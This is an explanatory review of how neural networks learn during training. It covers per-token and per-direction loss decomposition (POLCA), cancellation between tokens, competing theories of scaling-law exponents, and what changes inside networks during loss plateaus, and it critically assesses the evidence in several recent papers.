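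None of those 17 data sets had sharp transitions, so in most of these tasks averaging had hidden differences in the rate of gradual learning. Evans and colleagues did find sharp transitions in an eighteenth data set. It came from an experiment in which Rickard asked people to check sums such as F + 9 = O by counting through the alphabet. In 71% of the practice series, people switched sharply to a faster method, which Rickard explained as remembering the answer instead of counting. About half of all the series still included occasional slow responses after the switch.

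Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam argued in 2004 that the gradual learning curve in animal conditioning experiments is largely a product of averaging, and that most individual animals begin to respond quite abruptly. Harris followed their suggestion to fit a separate curve to each animal, using rats that were learning to approach a food dispenser. The rats often started responding late, but their responses then increased relatively gradually. A model in which learning grows from the first trial but affects behaviour only after crossing a threshold fitted just as well as a curve with a built-in delay. An animal that starts responding late may therefore have started learning earlier.

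### Splitting the loss by example and by direction

In a language model, the averaging is over tokens instead of people. Plotting the loss on each token separately removes this averaging, but it doesn't help if a token depends on several skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore also split each token's loss by the direction in which the weights moved, a method they call Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA).

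A model's weights define a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training traces a path through that space. A direction is a particular combination of changes to all the weights. The researchers assume that learning a skill moves the weights in a characteristic direction, so that this movement will simultaneously lower the loss on tokens that need the skill.

They first choose the directions. At each of a series of checkpoints, they use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, to find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to those already chosen. Steep curvature can also mean that the weights are bouncing from side to side, so they discard directions along which the average loss did not fall over the whole of training.

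The next step is to divide up the change in loss between consecutive checkpoints. For token x and direction b, the main term is

(slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance the weights moved along b)

and a smaller term corrects for curvature. For example, suppose the weights move 0.2 units along one direction, in which the loss on a token slopes downwards at 3 nats per unit. POLCA credits that movement with a fall of 0.6 nats. If the weights also move 0.1 units along another direction, in which the token's loss slopes upwards at 5 nats per unit, POLCA attributes a rise of 0.5 nats to it. The token's actual loss falls by only 0.1 nats. Adding up these amounts from the start of training gives each token a separate curve for every direction.

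Finally, the researchers take one direction at a time and group tokens whose curves have similar shapes. They first leave out the tokens for which movement in that direction raised the loss, and the clustering algorithm sets outliers aside. Because they cluster each direction separately, the same token can belong to several groups, one for each skill needed to predict it.

### Finding carries in addition

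Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried the method on a task where they knew which skills to expect. They trained a three-layer transformer with about 9 million parameters to add pairs of three-digit numbers. To get the tens digit of 257 + 165, the model has to add 5, 6 and the 1 carried from the units. The researchers wanted to know whether the clusters would separate digits that receive a carry from digits that don't.

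Clustering the tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the four digit positions, which the model learned at different times, but it didn't separate out the tokens that involved a carry. These made up 51.4% of the best cluster, which is close to chance, since random digits produce a carry into the tens or hundreds column a little under half the time. In the best POLCA cluster the figure was 97.3%, and that cluster contained about three-quarters of the carry tokens that the algorithm had not set aside as outliers.

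The researchers also looked for what they call hidden breakthroughs. They dated each token's breakthrough to the point where its curve bends most sharply, and counted a cluster as having a hidden one if the average date came after step 1,000, when the aggregate loss had levelled off. They ran both tests on several other ways of splitting the loss:

| What the researchers clustered | Share of carries in the best cluster | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
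|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss of each token | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Loss split by random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| Loss split by Hessian directions, with the checkpoints shuffled | 85.6% | 30.4% |
| Loss split by Hessian directions (POLCA) | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The most informative comparison is with random directions, which picked out carries almost as well as the Hessian directions did, although the best random cluster contained fewer of the carry tokens. Most of the improvement over ordinary loss curves therefore seems to come from splitting the loss by direction, rather than from the choice of directions. This makes the finding about carries more robust, because it doesn't depend on one special set of directions. It also helps anyone who wants to apply the method to larger models, where Hessian directions take a lot of computation.

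The hidden breakthroughs, however, almost vanish with random directions, and Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that the high figure for POLCA is mostly due to how they constructed the directions. The definition is also generous, because every curve has a point where it bends most sharply, even one with no abrupt change. The test therefore shows when a curve changed most but not how suddenly. Since it records only one bend per curve, it also tends to miss a late breakthrough in an ordinary loss curve that has a larger bend early in training. The 35.5% figure is therefore better evidence of late changes along particular directions than of sudden changes.

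Two other choices favour POLCA in this comparison. The researchers tuned the clustering settings for the addition task and chose Hessian directions because they performed best there. They also reported the best cluster across all directions, whereas ordinary loss curves were clustered only once, so POLCA had many more chances to produce a pure group by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because the three best POLCA clusters each contained more than 90% carries.

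### Breakthroughs in English, and what they are

For a more realistic test, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They kept 26 of 30 directions, and 22 of those had at least one cluster that they could describe with one or two parts of speech, such as tokens that follow a punctuation mark.

In one cluster, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and the loss along the relevant direction fell abruptly. Along another direction, when the loss fell for one group of tokens, it tended to rise for another. One group consisted of appositives, which are phrases that rename the noun before them, like "a retired judge" in "my neighbour, a retired judge, agreed". The other consisted of similar-looking noun phrases with a different role, such as items in a list.

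The English results are harder to assess than the addition results because nobody has a list of the skills a model needs for Wikipedia. The automatic labels cover only the parts of speech of a token and the three before it, so they miss any skill that depends on meaning or longer context. The researchers refined the labels by hand after reading the ten examples nearest the centre of each cluster, which are the examples most likely to look alike. The count of 22 out of 26 would be more persuasive if it were compared with the same count for random groups of tokens, since a few parts of speech make up much of any English text.

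The ordinary losses of these clusters stayed smooth when the losses along single directions changed suddenly. When the researchers clustered the tokens by ordinary loss, they found breakthroughs only very early in training. In the worked example with two networks, smooth individual curves would be evidence for gradual learning. Kangaslahti and colleagues instead interpret them as the combined effect of many sudden changes in different directions. That may be right, and the addition experiment shows that tokens share skills which their ordinary losses don't reveal. But this interpretation makes the idea of sudden learning much harder to refute, because a smooth curve at any level can always be attributed to averaging at the level below.

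Splitting a curve can produce jumps that don't correspond to any change in the network's behaviour. Any smooth curve can be written as the sum of a curve with a sudden drop and another with a sudden rise at the same moment. If POLCA attributes a fall of 0.6 nats in a token's loss to one direction and a simultaneous rise of 0.5 nats to another, the model's prediction for that token has barely changed. The fall counts as an event only if its direction corresponds to something real in the network.

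A direction also differs from a circuit because it can involve weights in every layer and, as the researchers note, may mix several concepts. To connect the carry cluster to a mechanism, they would have to show that the direction matters for carrying in particular. One test would be to undo the trained model's movement along that direction and check whether the model starts getting carries wrong while still adding other digits correctly. Without such a test, POLCA is most useful for identifying which tokens to examine together and when in training to examine them.

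All of this evidence comes from small models measured very often. In the addition experiment, the researchers calculated each test token's loss every 20 training steps, whereas most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

### Gains that cancel losses

Sudden changes at different times average out to a smooth decline. Changes in opposite directions can cancel even when they happen at the same time, so the aggregate loss may hardly move while the losses on individual tokens change a lot. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found widespread cancellation of this kind in models with 14 million to 472 million parameters.

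They began with a bend in the aggregate curve. When they plotted loss against training steps with both axes on a logarithmic scale, each curve consisted of two nearly straight lines, a steep one and then a much shallower one. The lines met after about 5,000 steps. Mircea and colleagues call this bend loss deceleration. After it, the loss roughly follows

L(T) = L_d (t_d / T)^r

where t_d is the step at which the lines meet, L_d is the loss there and r is the steepness of the second line. In the smallest model, r was 0.013, so doubling the length of training after the bend lowered the loss by only about 0.9%. For the model with 472 million parameters, r was 0.035 and the reduction was about 2.4%. Larger models also had a lower loss at the bend, and two published models with 1 and 7 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

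Training could slow down like this for two reasons. The losses on individual tokens might be changing less, or they might be changing as much as before but in opposite directions. To separate the two, the researchers compared each token's loss at step t with its loss at step 2t. They called the average size of the change M, ignoring whether it was a rise or a fall, and the proportion that cancelled out D. The change in the aggregate loss is then

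|ΔL| = M(1 − D)

If the loss on one token falls by 0.6 nats and the loss on another rises by 0.4, the average size of the change is 0.5 nats, but the mean loss falls by only 0.1. Four-fifths of the change cancels out, so D is 0.8.

During the deceleration, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would have made progress 1.5 times slower, and D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would have made it 10 times slower. Most of the slowdown therefore came from cancellation. By the end, the loss on an average token was still changing by half a nat per doubling of training steps, but 95% of that movement canceled out in the aggregate loss, which changed by only about 0.025 nats.

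Mircea and colleagues call this state zero-sum learning, because the model can hardly improve on some tokens without getting worse on others. They trace it to each token's gradient, the direction in weight space that would change its loss fastest. Near the bend in the loss curve, these gradients came to oppose one another almost completely. The researchers also considered whether the updates had become so large that they overshot the best weights for some tokens. They found no sign of this, because the loss surface became flatter along the direction of the updates.

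The measurements are better evidence that the cancellation happens than of why it happens. The formula with M and D is true by definition, so it would hold for any training run. Opposing gradients are also expected when an average stops improving, because the individual gradients must sum to zero at a minimum of the average loss. D was lower when the researchers compared checkpoints that were further apart, which suggests that some of the cancellation is temporary back-and-forth movement rather than a lasting exchange of one ability for another.

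The link to model size is even more tentative. Larger models had less cancellation after the bend, and Mircea and colleagues suggest that extra parameters leave more directions in which many tokens can improve together. They hope that reducing the conflict directly could improve a model without making it bigger. An experiment that reduced the conflict while keeping model size and data fixed would test whether the conflict causes the slowdown or only accompanies it.

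## What a power law says about what is learned

When researchers plot the final losses of many networks against model size or the amount of training data, the points usually lie close to a power law. The same form often fits the later part of a single training run. Some theories explain the exponent of this law by the skills a network learns, so measuring it would reveal something about those skills. Others derive similar exponents from causes unrelated to particular skills or circuits.

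### The parts of a scaling law

Scaling laws for model size, data or training time have the same form as the one for computation given earlier. For any such quantity x,

L(x) = L\* + A x^(−a)

L\* is called the irreducible loss, A the coefficient and a the exponent. The reducible loss is the part above L\*. Doubling x multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−a), so it halves when a is 1 but falls by only 7% when a is 0.1.

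Researchers observe only L, so they must estimate all three constants from the same points, and an error in L\* changes the estimated exponent. Suppose a family of models with N parameters has a loss of 1.76 + 374/N^(1/3) nats, which is realistic for language models. The loss is 2.57 nats at 100 million parameters, 2.13 at 1 billion and 1.93 at 10 billion. Someone who assumed L\* was zero would calculate an exponent of 0.08 from the first two models and 0.04 from the last two, although the true exponent is 1/3.

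This may have happened in practice. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, point out that Kaplan and colleagues implicitly set the irreducible loss to zero in 2020 and found an exponent of 0.095 for data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the irreducible loss in their 2022 study of the Chinchilla models and found an exponent of 0.28.

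### Skills learned in order of frequency

The best-known theory that connects the exponent to skills comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills, or quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. Networks learn the most frequently used skills first, and the frequencies follow a power law like the one Zipf found for words. The network needs the kth most common skill on a share of tokens

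p_k ∝ k^(−(a+1))

If every skill lowers the loss on its tokens by the same amount, the reducible loss after learning n skills is proportional to the share of tokens that need one of the others:

Σ p_k over k > n ≈ constant × ∫ₙ^∞ k^(−(a+1)) dk ∝ n^(−a)

With a = 1, for example, the skills after the tenth account for 5.8% of tokens and those after the twentieth for 3.0%, so doubling the number of skills learned roughly halves the reducible loss.

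Michaud and colleagues assume that each skill takes up the same number of parameters, which gives an exponent of a for model size. For data, they assume that a network learns a skill once it has seen enough examples of it. Rarer skills then need proportionally more data, so n grows as D^(1/(a+1)) for D examples, and the exponent is a/(a+1). The exponent for training steps is the same if the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. In an earlier variant by Hutter, a single example is enough to learn a feature, which also gives a power law on average, but the curve varies more from one training set to another.

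Even if all this is right, the exponent shows only how quickly the frequencies fall. It doesn't identify the skills or the circuits that carry them out.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on 500 artificial puzzles. In each one, a network had to work out whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different puzzles, and the average loss fell as a power law. But the exponent for training steps was about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, partly because the networks learned rare puzzles faster than expected. Working backwards from 0.45 would give a = 0.82, about twice the true value.

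Nobody has a list of the skills that predicting ordinary text requires, so the researchers tried to infer them from gradients. They reasoned that tokens relying on the same part of a network should have similar gradients. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, compared their gradients in pairs, and sorted the tokens into clusters. Many clusters made sense. In one, the model had to continue a numerical sequence, and the correct tokens were different numbers.

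The cluster sizes were a much weaker test. The mean loss of the Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, once the researchers left out the largest of the seven, which did not fit. The theory therefore predicts that a plot of cluster size against rank should have a slope of −1.083 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope was −1.24, and Michaud and colleagues put its uncertainty at 0.2 or more, which makes it compatible with any loss exponent from about 0.04 to 0.44. When they tried the method on the puzzles, where the correct slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. The 0.083 was also fitted to the whole mean loss, without subtracting the irreducible part, so it may be far too low for the reason given above.

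They also looked at how the loss on single tokens changed with model size. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular size, as if predicting them required just one skill. They call these tokens monogenic, by analogy with traits that depend on a single gene. On most tokens, the loss dropped at several sizes. According to the theory, these tokens are polygenic, meaning they depend on several skills.

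The distinction makes the theory more plausible for language but harder to refute, for the same reason as when researchers split each token's loss by direction. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also note that some of the sharp drops could be noise, because they did only one run at each size.

A pair of exponents can be evidence against a theory even though neither of them could confirm it. Without needing a list of skills, this theory predicts that the exponent for data, a/(a+1), should be smaller than the exponent for model size, a. Hoffmann and colleagues' original figures, 0.28 for data and 0.34 for size, agree with this. But when Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla results in 2024, they got about 0.37 for data and 0.35 for size. Michaud and colleagues considered the published exponents too messy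 to settle the question with. If the later figures are right, however, the simplest version of the theory is wrong for those models.

### Other routes to a power law

Sharma and Kaplan explain the power law without referring to skills. They suppose the data lie near a d-dimensional surface, or manifold. A network with N parameters in effect divides this surface into about N patches and fits a linear function to each one. The width of a patch shrinks as N^(−1/d), the error of a linear fit shrinks as the square of the width, and the loss shrinks as the square of the error. The exponent is therefore about 4/d, so on this theory it measures the dimension of the data. A 12-dimensional surface, for example, would give an exponent of about 1/3.

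It is unclear what the surface would be for text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold. Its experiments used random walks on graphs, in which each token is a point and the next token is one of its neighbours. In one set, power laws fitted the losses with about one-fifteenth the mean squared error of exponentials.

Percolation theory, which studies how clusters form when points are joined at random, connects the first two explanations. In Brill's 2024 model of data, one regime produces many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and these clusters act like Michaud's skills. In the other regime, a single cluster dominates and acts like a manifold. The same kind of random process can therefore generate either kind of data, and a power law in the loss doesn't show which kind a network has learned from.

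Bahri and colleagues distinguish two regimes by what limits the network. In the resolution-limited regime, the network has too few parameters or examples to capture the fine structure of the data, and the exponent depends on that structure. In the variance-limited regime, the limit is random variation around a solution the network would otherwise reach, and the exponent is 1 regardless of the data. For example, if m redundant subnetworks do the same job with independent errors, the error of their average shrinks as 1/√m and the squared error as 1/m. The loss then follows a power law even though the larger network has learned no new skill.

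*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that the exponent depends on the data. It proposes that more data mainly lets a model use words further back. Correlations between tokens weaken with distance n, roughly as n^(−β), while chance correlations in a sample of P tokens are about P^(−1/2) in size. A model can therefore learn to use only tokens up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). Uncertainty about the next token falls with the length n of usable context as n^(−γ), so the loss exponent is γ/(2β).

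Both statistics can be measured without looking at how the loss changes with P. The formula gives 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and 0.141 for Wikipedia text. Small transformers trained on different amounts of each text had loss curves consistent with these predictions. Cagnetta and colleagues also measured the loss separately for each length of context. The resulting curves looked quite different, but they fell onto a single curve when the researchers rescaled them using β and γ.

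This goes further than fitting an exponent because it uses the statistics of the text to predict the exponent and a pattern in the separate losses. It shows how much context the models could use, but not which heads carry the information. If the theory is right, different architectures should scale similarly. The test covered contexts of only a few tens of tokens, far shorter than those current language models handle.

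### Exponents that ignore the data

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that today's language models share a fixed set of exponents whatever text they learn from. They propose

L = L\* + c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ

where τ is training time, measured by adding up the learning rate over all steps, m is the model's width and ℓ is its number of layers. The data and the details of the architecture affect the coefficients but not the exponents. Each of the three terms has its own explanation, which Liu and Gore developed with others in earlier papers.

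The exponent for training time comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. A confident prediction requires large differences between scores. Let β now stand for the typical size of those differences. On an input where one score leads clearly, the loss falls exponentially as β grows. But on a share of inputs proportional to 1/β the top two scores are nearly tied, and these inputs dominate the average, so the mean loss falls only as 1/β. Its slope is then proportional to 1/β², which gives

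dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β², so β ∝ τ^(1/3) and L − L\* ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Liu and colleagues derived this exponent for a one-layer network, and it holds only while β is large but still well below its ideal value. In the Pythia models, the loss fell with an exponent close to 1/3. The spread of the scores also grew at about the predicted rate, but then it levelled off while the loss kept falling as before, so growing scores can't explain the later part of the curve. Liu and colleagues attribute that part to changes in the direction of the weights, but give only an informal argument for why the exponent should stay the same.

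The width term comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Only m directions can be at right angles to each other in m dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap and interfere. For random directions, the mean squared overlap is 1/m. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, varied the amount of superposition in small networks trained to compress and reconstruct artificial data. With little superposition, the networks stored only the most frequent features, so the exponent depended on the feature frequencies, much as in the quantization model. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequencies.

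In four families of language models, the exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04, and overlaps in the final layer, which produces the scores for each token, shrank roughly as 1/m. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) accepts this as support for an interpretation of that layer, but not as showing what makes the loss scale throughout the network.

For depth, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, argue that many layers make similar small corrections whose errors partly cancel. As with the redundant subnetworks, this gives an exponent of 1. But the exponent alone couldn't establish this explanation, because in their toy networks, layers that approximated a smooth series of steps also gave an exponent near 1 early in training, though it later rose to about 3. They therefore looked at how each layer changed the model's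 activations. In one Pythia model, the middle layers made small and fairly even changes for 99.6% of tokens, and the changes made by neighbouring layers were only weakly related, which fits averaging out errors better than a smooth process.

They acknowledge that some other mechanism might produce the same exponent and the same activations. Their account also allows for specialised circuits. When they traced how a Pythia model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", they found one group of layers that seemed to gather information about the Space Needle and a later group that extracted the city. Averaging could happen within each group.

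### How well the fixed exponents fit

Liu and Gore checked their formula against Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer, another large family of language models. They mostly fixed the exponents and fitted only the coefficients, but they also reported fits with free exponents. The table compares those fits with the earlier one from the paper on depth.

| Models | Time or data | Width | Depth | Model size |
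|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pythia, four models | 0.31 to 0.37 | | | |
| Chinchilla, earlier fit | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | |
| Chinchilla, Liu and Gore | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | |
| Farseer | 0.349 ± 0.009 | | | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The prediction for model size follows from the other two. The number of parameters N is roughly proportional to m²ℓ, so if width m and depth ℓ grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3).

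The agreement is good for such a simple formula, although several estimates differ from the prediction by more than two standard errors. The standard errors are probably too small, since the data exponent for Chinchilla moved from 0.30 to 0.34 between two fits to largely the same runs, several times the stated error. Liu and Gore left out 10 of the 245 Chinchilla runs and 80 of the 404 Farseer runs as insufficiently trained. They chose how many to drop by minimising the uncertainty of the fit with fixed exponents, then tested free exponents on the same selection.

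The evidence is weaker for width and depth than for time, as Liu and Gore say of Pythia. They estimated both coefficients and the irreducible loss from only six models. In Farseer, width and depth grow in exact proportion, so the data can't separate their effects.

If Liu and Gore are right, models with quite different skills and circuits should have the same exponents. The coefficients would reflect the data, but also many other choices. Pythia's data coefficient is about twice Chinchilla's, and Liu and Gore suggest that Pythia's large batches may be partly responsible.

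They also have to explain why Cagnetta and colleagues found exponents of only 0.14 to 0.19. They suggest that those exponents describe an early stage of training, when predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that the 1/3 law holds later. Part of the disagreement may arise because Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled the whole loss at each context length without subtracting an irreducible part, which tends to lower an exponent.

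### Observations that would separate the theories

Per-token losses can help test whether larger models improve by learning discrete skills or by reducing interference between features. If a token depends on a single skill, its loss should drop at about the same model size in every seed. Reduced interference should instead lower the loss on many tokens gradually as models get wider. Michaud and colleagues suggest training several seeds at each size to check whether the apparent sudden drops persist.

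A more decisive experiment would make the rarer kinds of text in the training data much rarer, then train a new family of models on it. The quantization model predicts that the exponent would change, while Liu and Gore predict that only the coefficient would. Their prediction has a limit, because in the superposition experiments the width exponent rose above 1 once the frequencies fell more steeply than about k^(−1.5). The time exponent needs the same test, since *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) found that it depended on the statistics of the data in a toy model without superposition. The depth exponent needs it too, since *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) notes that an earlier theory, for a simplified form of attention, ties it to a power law in the data. The same paper points out that the averaging account doesn't explain why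 layers become similar.

Coefficients could also test a theory that predicted them before training. Liu and Gore's formula implies that the best ratio of width to depth is c₂/(2c₃), or about 64 for Chinchilla, and real models have ratios not far from that. But any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%, so the match is weak support for the formula.

Internal measurements have been the most informative so far, and have revealed things that the loss curves alone would not have. The activations helped distinguish two explanations of the depth exponent, and the scores in Pythia showed that the derivation of the time exponent was incomplete.

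### How regular the curves can be

The rescaled training curves described earlier are even more regular than the exponents. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* reports that, when the learning rate decays, the curves can differ less between model sizes than a single model's curves differ between random seeds. The transformers had about 10 to 80 million parameters and learned to predict either small images or chess moves.

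A short calculation accounts for much of this. Suppose the reducible loss of a model with p parameters after t tokens is t^(−μ) + p^(−ν). The best use of a fixed amount of computation keeps the two terms in a constant ratio r at the end of training. If x is the fraction of training completed, the loss relative to its final value is

(r x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

The curve is then the same for models of every size. The calculation assumes a constant learning rate, and the researchers needed an additional model of training noise to explain why the curves agree more closely when the rate decays. Neither argument involves what the networks learn.

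The collapse is still useful for checking a training setup. When the researchers scaled the learning rate badly, the rescaled curves separated even among small models whose final losses were almost identical. Such a separation is a sign that training has stopped scaling consistently, but it doesn't show that larger models use new circuits.

### One power law and a claimed change in capabilities

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) claims that Pythia's smooth scaling law does not show a reversal in how the models' abilities are related. A power law with an irreducible term fits the losses of all eight models, with only 0.8% variation around the fitted reducible loss. Amin reports that, in small models, better scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, go with worse scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Above about 3.5 billion parameters, Amin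 claims that scores on both tests improve together.

The first half of this claim is credible. Across the Pythia family, the two scores have a correlation of −0.989, so one rose as the other fell, while the loss declined smoothly. The power law did not show this, and there was no reason to expect it to, because the loss is an average over ordinary text. Earlier researchers had already found that truthfulness scores can get worse as models grow and then recover.

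The evidence for a reversal within Pythia is poor. The correlation covers all eight Pythia models, although Amin's abstract presents it as a fact about models below the threshold of 3.5 billion parameters, and only six are that small. Amin's permutation test, which compares the real correlation with those from shuffled scores, gave a probability of 0.00004. Six models can be shuffled in only 720 ways, so a test on those alone could not have given a probability below about 0.001. A straight downward line through all eight models accounts for 98% of the variation, so any rise among the largest models would have to be small. Amin's 95% interval for the threshold runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, and its upper end exceeds the size of the largest Pythia model.

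A small error in a benchmark score can also change the sign of the coupling, which is the change in TruthfulQA between neighbouring models divided by the change in HellaSwag. If HellaSwag rises by 2 points and TruthfulQA falls by 0.5, the coupling is −0.25, but an error of one point in TruthfulQA would make it +0.25. The OLMo models had a coupling of exactly zero at the expected size, which Amin cites as independent confirmation. But that figure comes from a single pair of models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and Amin had used OLMo's scores to calibrate the predicted boundary.

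Amin attributes the conflict to models being too narrow, partly because dividing both scores by the model's width changes their correlation from −0.989 to +0.963. But dividing two numbers by the same growing quantity makes them fall together, so if every model scored exactly 30% on one test and 40% on the other, the divided scores would have a correlation of 1. Amin acknowledges that this can create a false positive correlation and relies instead on measurements inside the models. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the measured coupling fell from 0.725 in the activations to 0.639 at the output, and a wider output layer raised it to 0.805. These measurements are more relevant, but they concern the similarity of representations, not whether the model answers truthfully.

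A further experiment added a "truth direction" to the activations. According to the abstract, this corrected 60% of misaligned outputs, but according to the results section, it changed the output on 60% of prompts in one small model, and a changed output is not necessarily more truthful. To establish the reversal, researchers would need several seeds at each model size on both sides of the proposed threshold, with error bars on the two benchmark scores themselves.

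## What can change while the loss stays flat

During a plateau, training keeps adjusting the network's weights but the loss barely changes. A flat test loss means that the model's predictions have not improved much on average. For example, if the loss falls by less than 0.01 nats, the model can't have improved by a full nat on 1% of tokens unless it got worse on others. But the features and circuits inside the network may be changing quickly or not at all.

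### Five explanations for a plateau

At least five different things can be going on during a plateau, and telling them apart takes measurements other than the loss:

| What is happening | Evidence that would distinguish it |
|---|---|
| The network is learning nothing | Its features change no more than they would if the labels were random |
| A useful feature is growing slowly | A direct measure of the feature rises steadily before the loss falls |
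| Parts are forming that help only together | Probes find some of the parts, and supplying the missing one ends the plateau |
| Weights are moving without changing what the network does | Outputs stay the same on a wide range of inputs, including unusual ones |
| One mechanism is replacing another | Ablating the old mechanism does less and less harm, and ablating the new one does more |

Weight movement alone is a poor guide to what is changing inside a network while the loss stays flat, because differences between batches move the weights even when there is nothing to learn. Researchers have better measures for particular tasks, such as those that track the Fourier circuit for modular addition. The local learning coefficient is a more general measure. It describes how much room there is for low-loss weights around the current ones, and it can fall in stages while the loss is nearly constant.

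### Slow growth in sparse parity

Sparse parity, the odd-or-even task behind Michaud and colleagues' artificial puzzles, is the best-understood case of slow growth. The input has n random bits, but only k of them affect the answer, and the network has to learn which. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the answer y is the product of the k relevant bits. Flipping any one of these bits flips the answer, so a network that ignores even one of them can do no better than chance.

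In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained on this task stay near chance for a long time and then improve suddenly. They argue that the gradient favours the relevant bits from the start, rather than training wandering at random until it happens on them. If training were random in this way, a network halfway through the plateau would be no closer to the solution than a new one.

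Their argument can be followed with a single neuron that gives every bit the same weight. The neuron is a ReLU, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that is positive and zero otherwise, so here it is active when most bits are +1. The gradient on the weight of bit i is proportional to the average of

y × xᵢ × (1 if the neuron is active, 0 if not)

If bit i is relevant, xᵢ also appears in y, and the two copies cancel because xᵢ² = 1, leaving a product of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, the product has k + 1 bits. Whether most bits are +1 correlates more strongly with a product of few bits than with a product of many, so the relevant weights get larger gradients.

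When n is odd and k is even, the gradient on a relevant weight is exactly (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large as on an irrelevant one. With 101 bits, four of them relevant, the ratio is about 32. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap, because the Fourier coefficients of the neuron's on–off pattern are its correlations with products of bits. The two gradients here are only about 0.0004 and 0.00001, so it takes many examples to distinguish the difference from noise.

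The relevant weights can grow a lot before the loss moves. Barak and colleagues proved that a plateau occurs in a simplified network, which splits the input into k blocks with one relevant bit in each, computes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the sums together. On average, its output agrees with the right answer to the extent of the product of the k relevant weights. Suppose k is 4, all four weights equal v, and the loss is one minus the agreement. Then

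agreement = v⁴ and dv/dt = v³

Starting from v = 0.1, the weights take 44.4 units of time to reach 0.3 and only another 5.1 to reach 1. During the first 90% of training, the weights triple, but the agreement rises only from 0.0001 to 0.008, so the loss falls by less than 1%.

To distinguish this from a network that is learning nothing, Barak and colleagues measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values. This distance differed between training on parities and training on noise well before the loss did. But it doesn't identify what the network is computing, and parity is an extreme task because partial knowledge doesn't lower the loss. In ordinary text, a model that has half-learned a pattern can usually predict somewhat better.

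### Supplying the missing part

A plateau can also last because a network has only some of the parts it needs. Researchers can test this by giving the network a finished part and seeing whether the plateau disappears.

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied a one-layer transformer that read 16 numbers and had to add each to the one before it, modulo 17. The first output was a copy of the first input. During the plateau, the model got that output right but tended to repeat the same number in the other positions.

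The share of attention that went to the numbers needed for each sum rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss hardly fell. Multiplying attention to those numbers by ten made the model learn sooner, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau last longer.

They then gave a new network the embeddings and attention weights from a trained one, held these fixed, and trained the remaining layers from scratch. The plateau disappeared. Supplying the trained feed-forward layer, or the trained embeddings and output layer, made little difference. Attention was therefore the bottleneck, and the other parts could form quickly once it was in place. This experiment is stronger evidence for that conclusion than the rising attention share, which could have accompanied the drop in loss without causing it.

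*Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (Gopalani, Lubana and Hu, 2024) reports a similar sequence in an earlier experiment, in which BERT learned to fill in missing entries of a matrix. During the plateau, BERT only copied its input. After the loss dropped, it predicted the missing entries, and its attention heads had patterns suited to the task.

### Quiet features

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition, searching a graph and finding the run of numbers with the largest sum, and probed them for the intermediate results that a textbook algorithm would use. In six tasks, as the amount of computation increased, the best loss for that amount changed slowly and then fell rapidly. Before the rapid fall, the loss was almost constant on addition but declined gradually on multiplication and breadth-first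 search. Single training runs had similar transitions.

Probes could read some intermediate results before the loss fell, and the researchers call these quiet features. In binary addition, one was the carry and another was the next bit of the first number. Each output bit depends on whether two input bits and a carry contain an odd number of ones, so it is a small parity problem. With the carry and only one of the input bits, a model still has only an even chance of predicting the output bit correctly.

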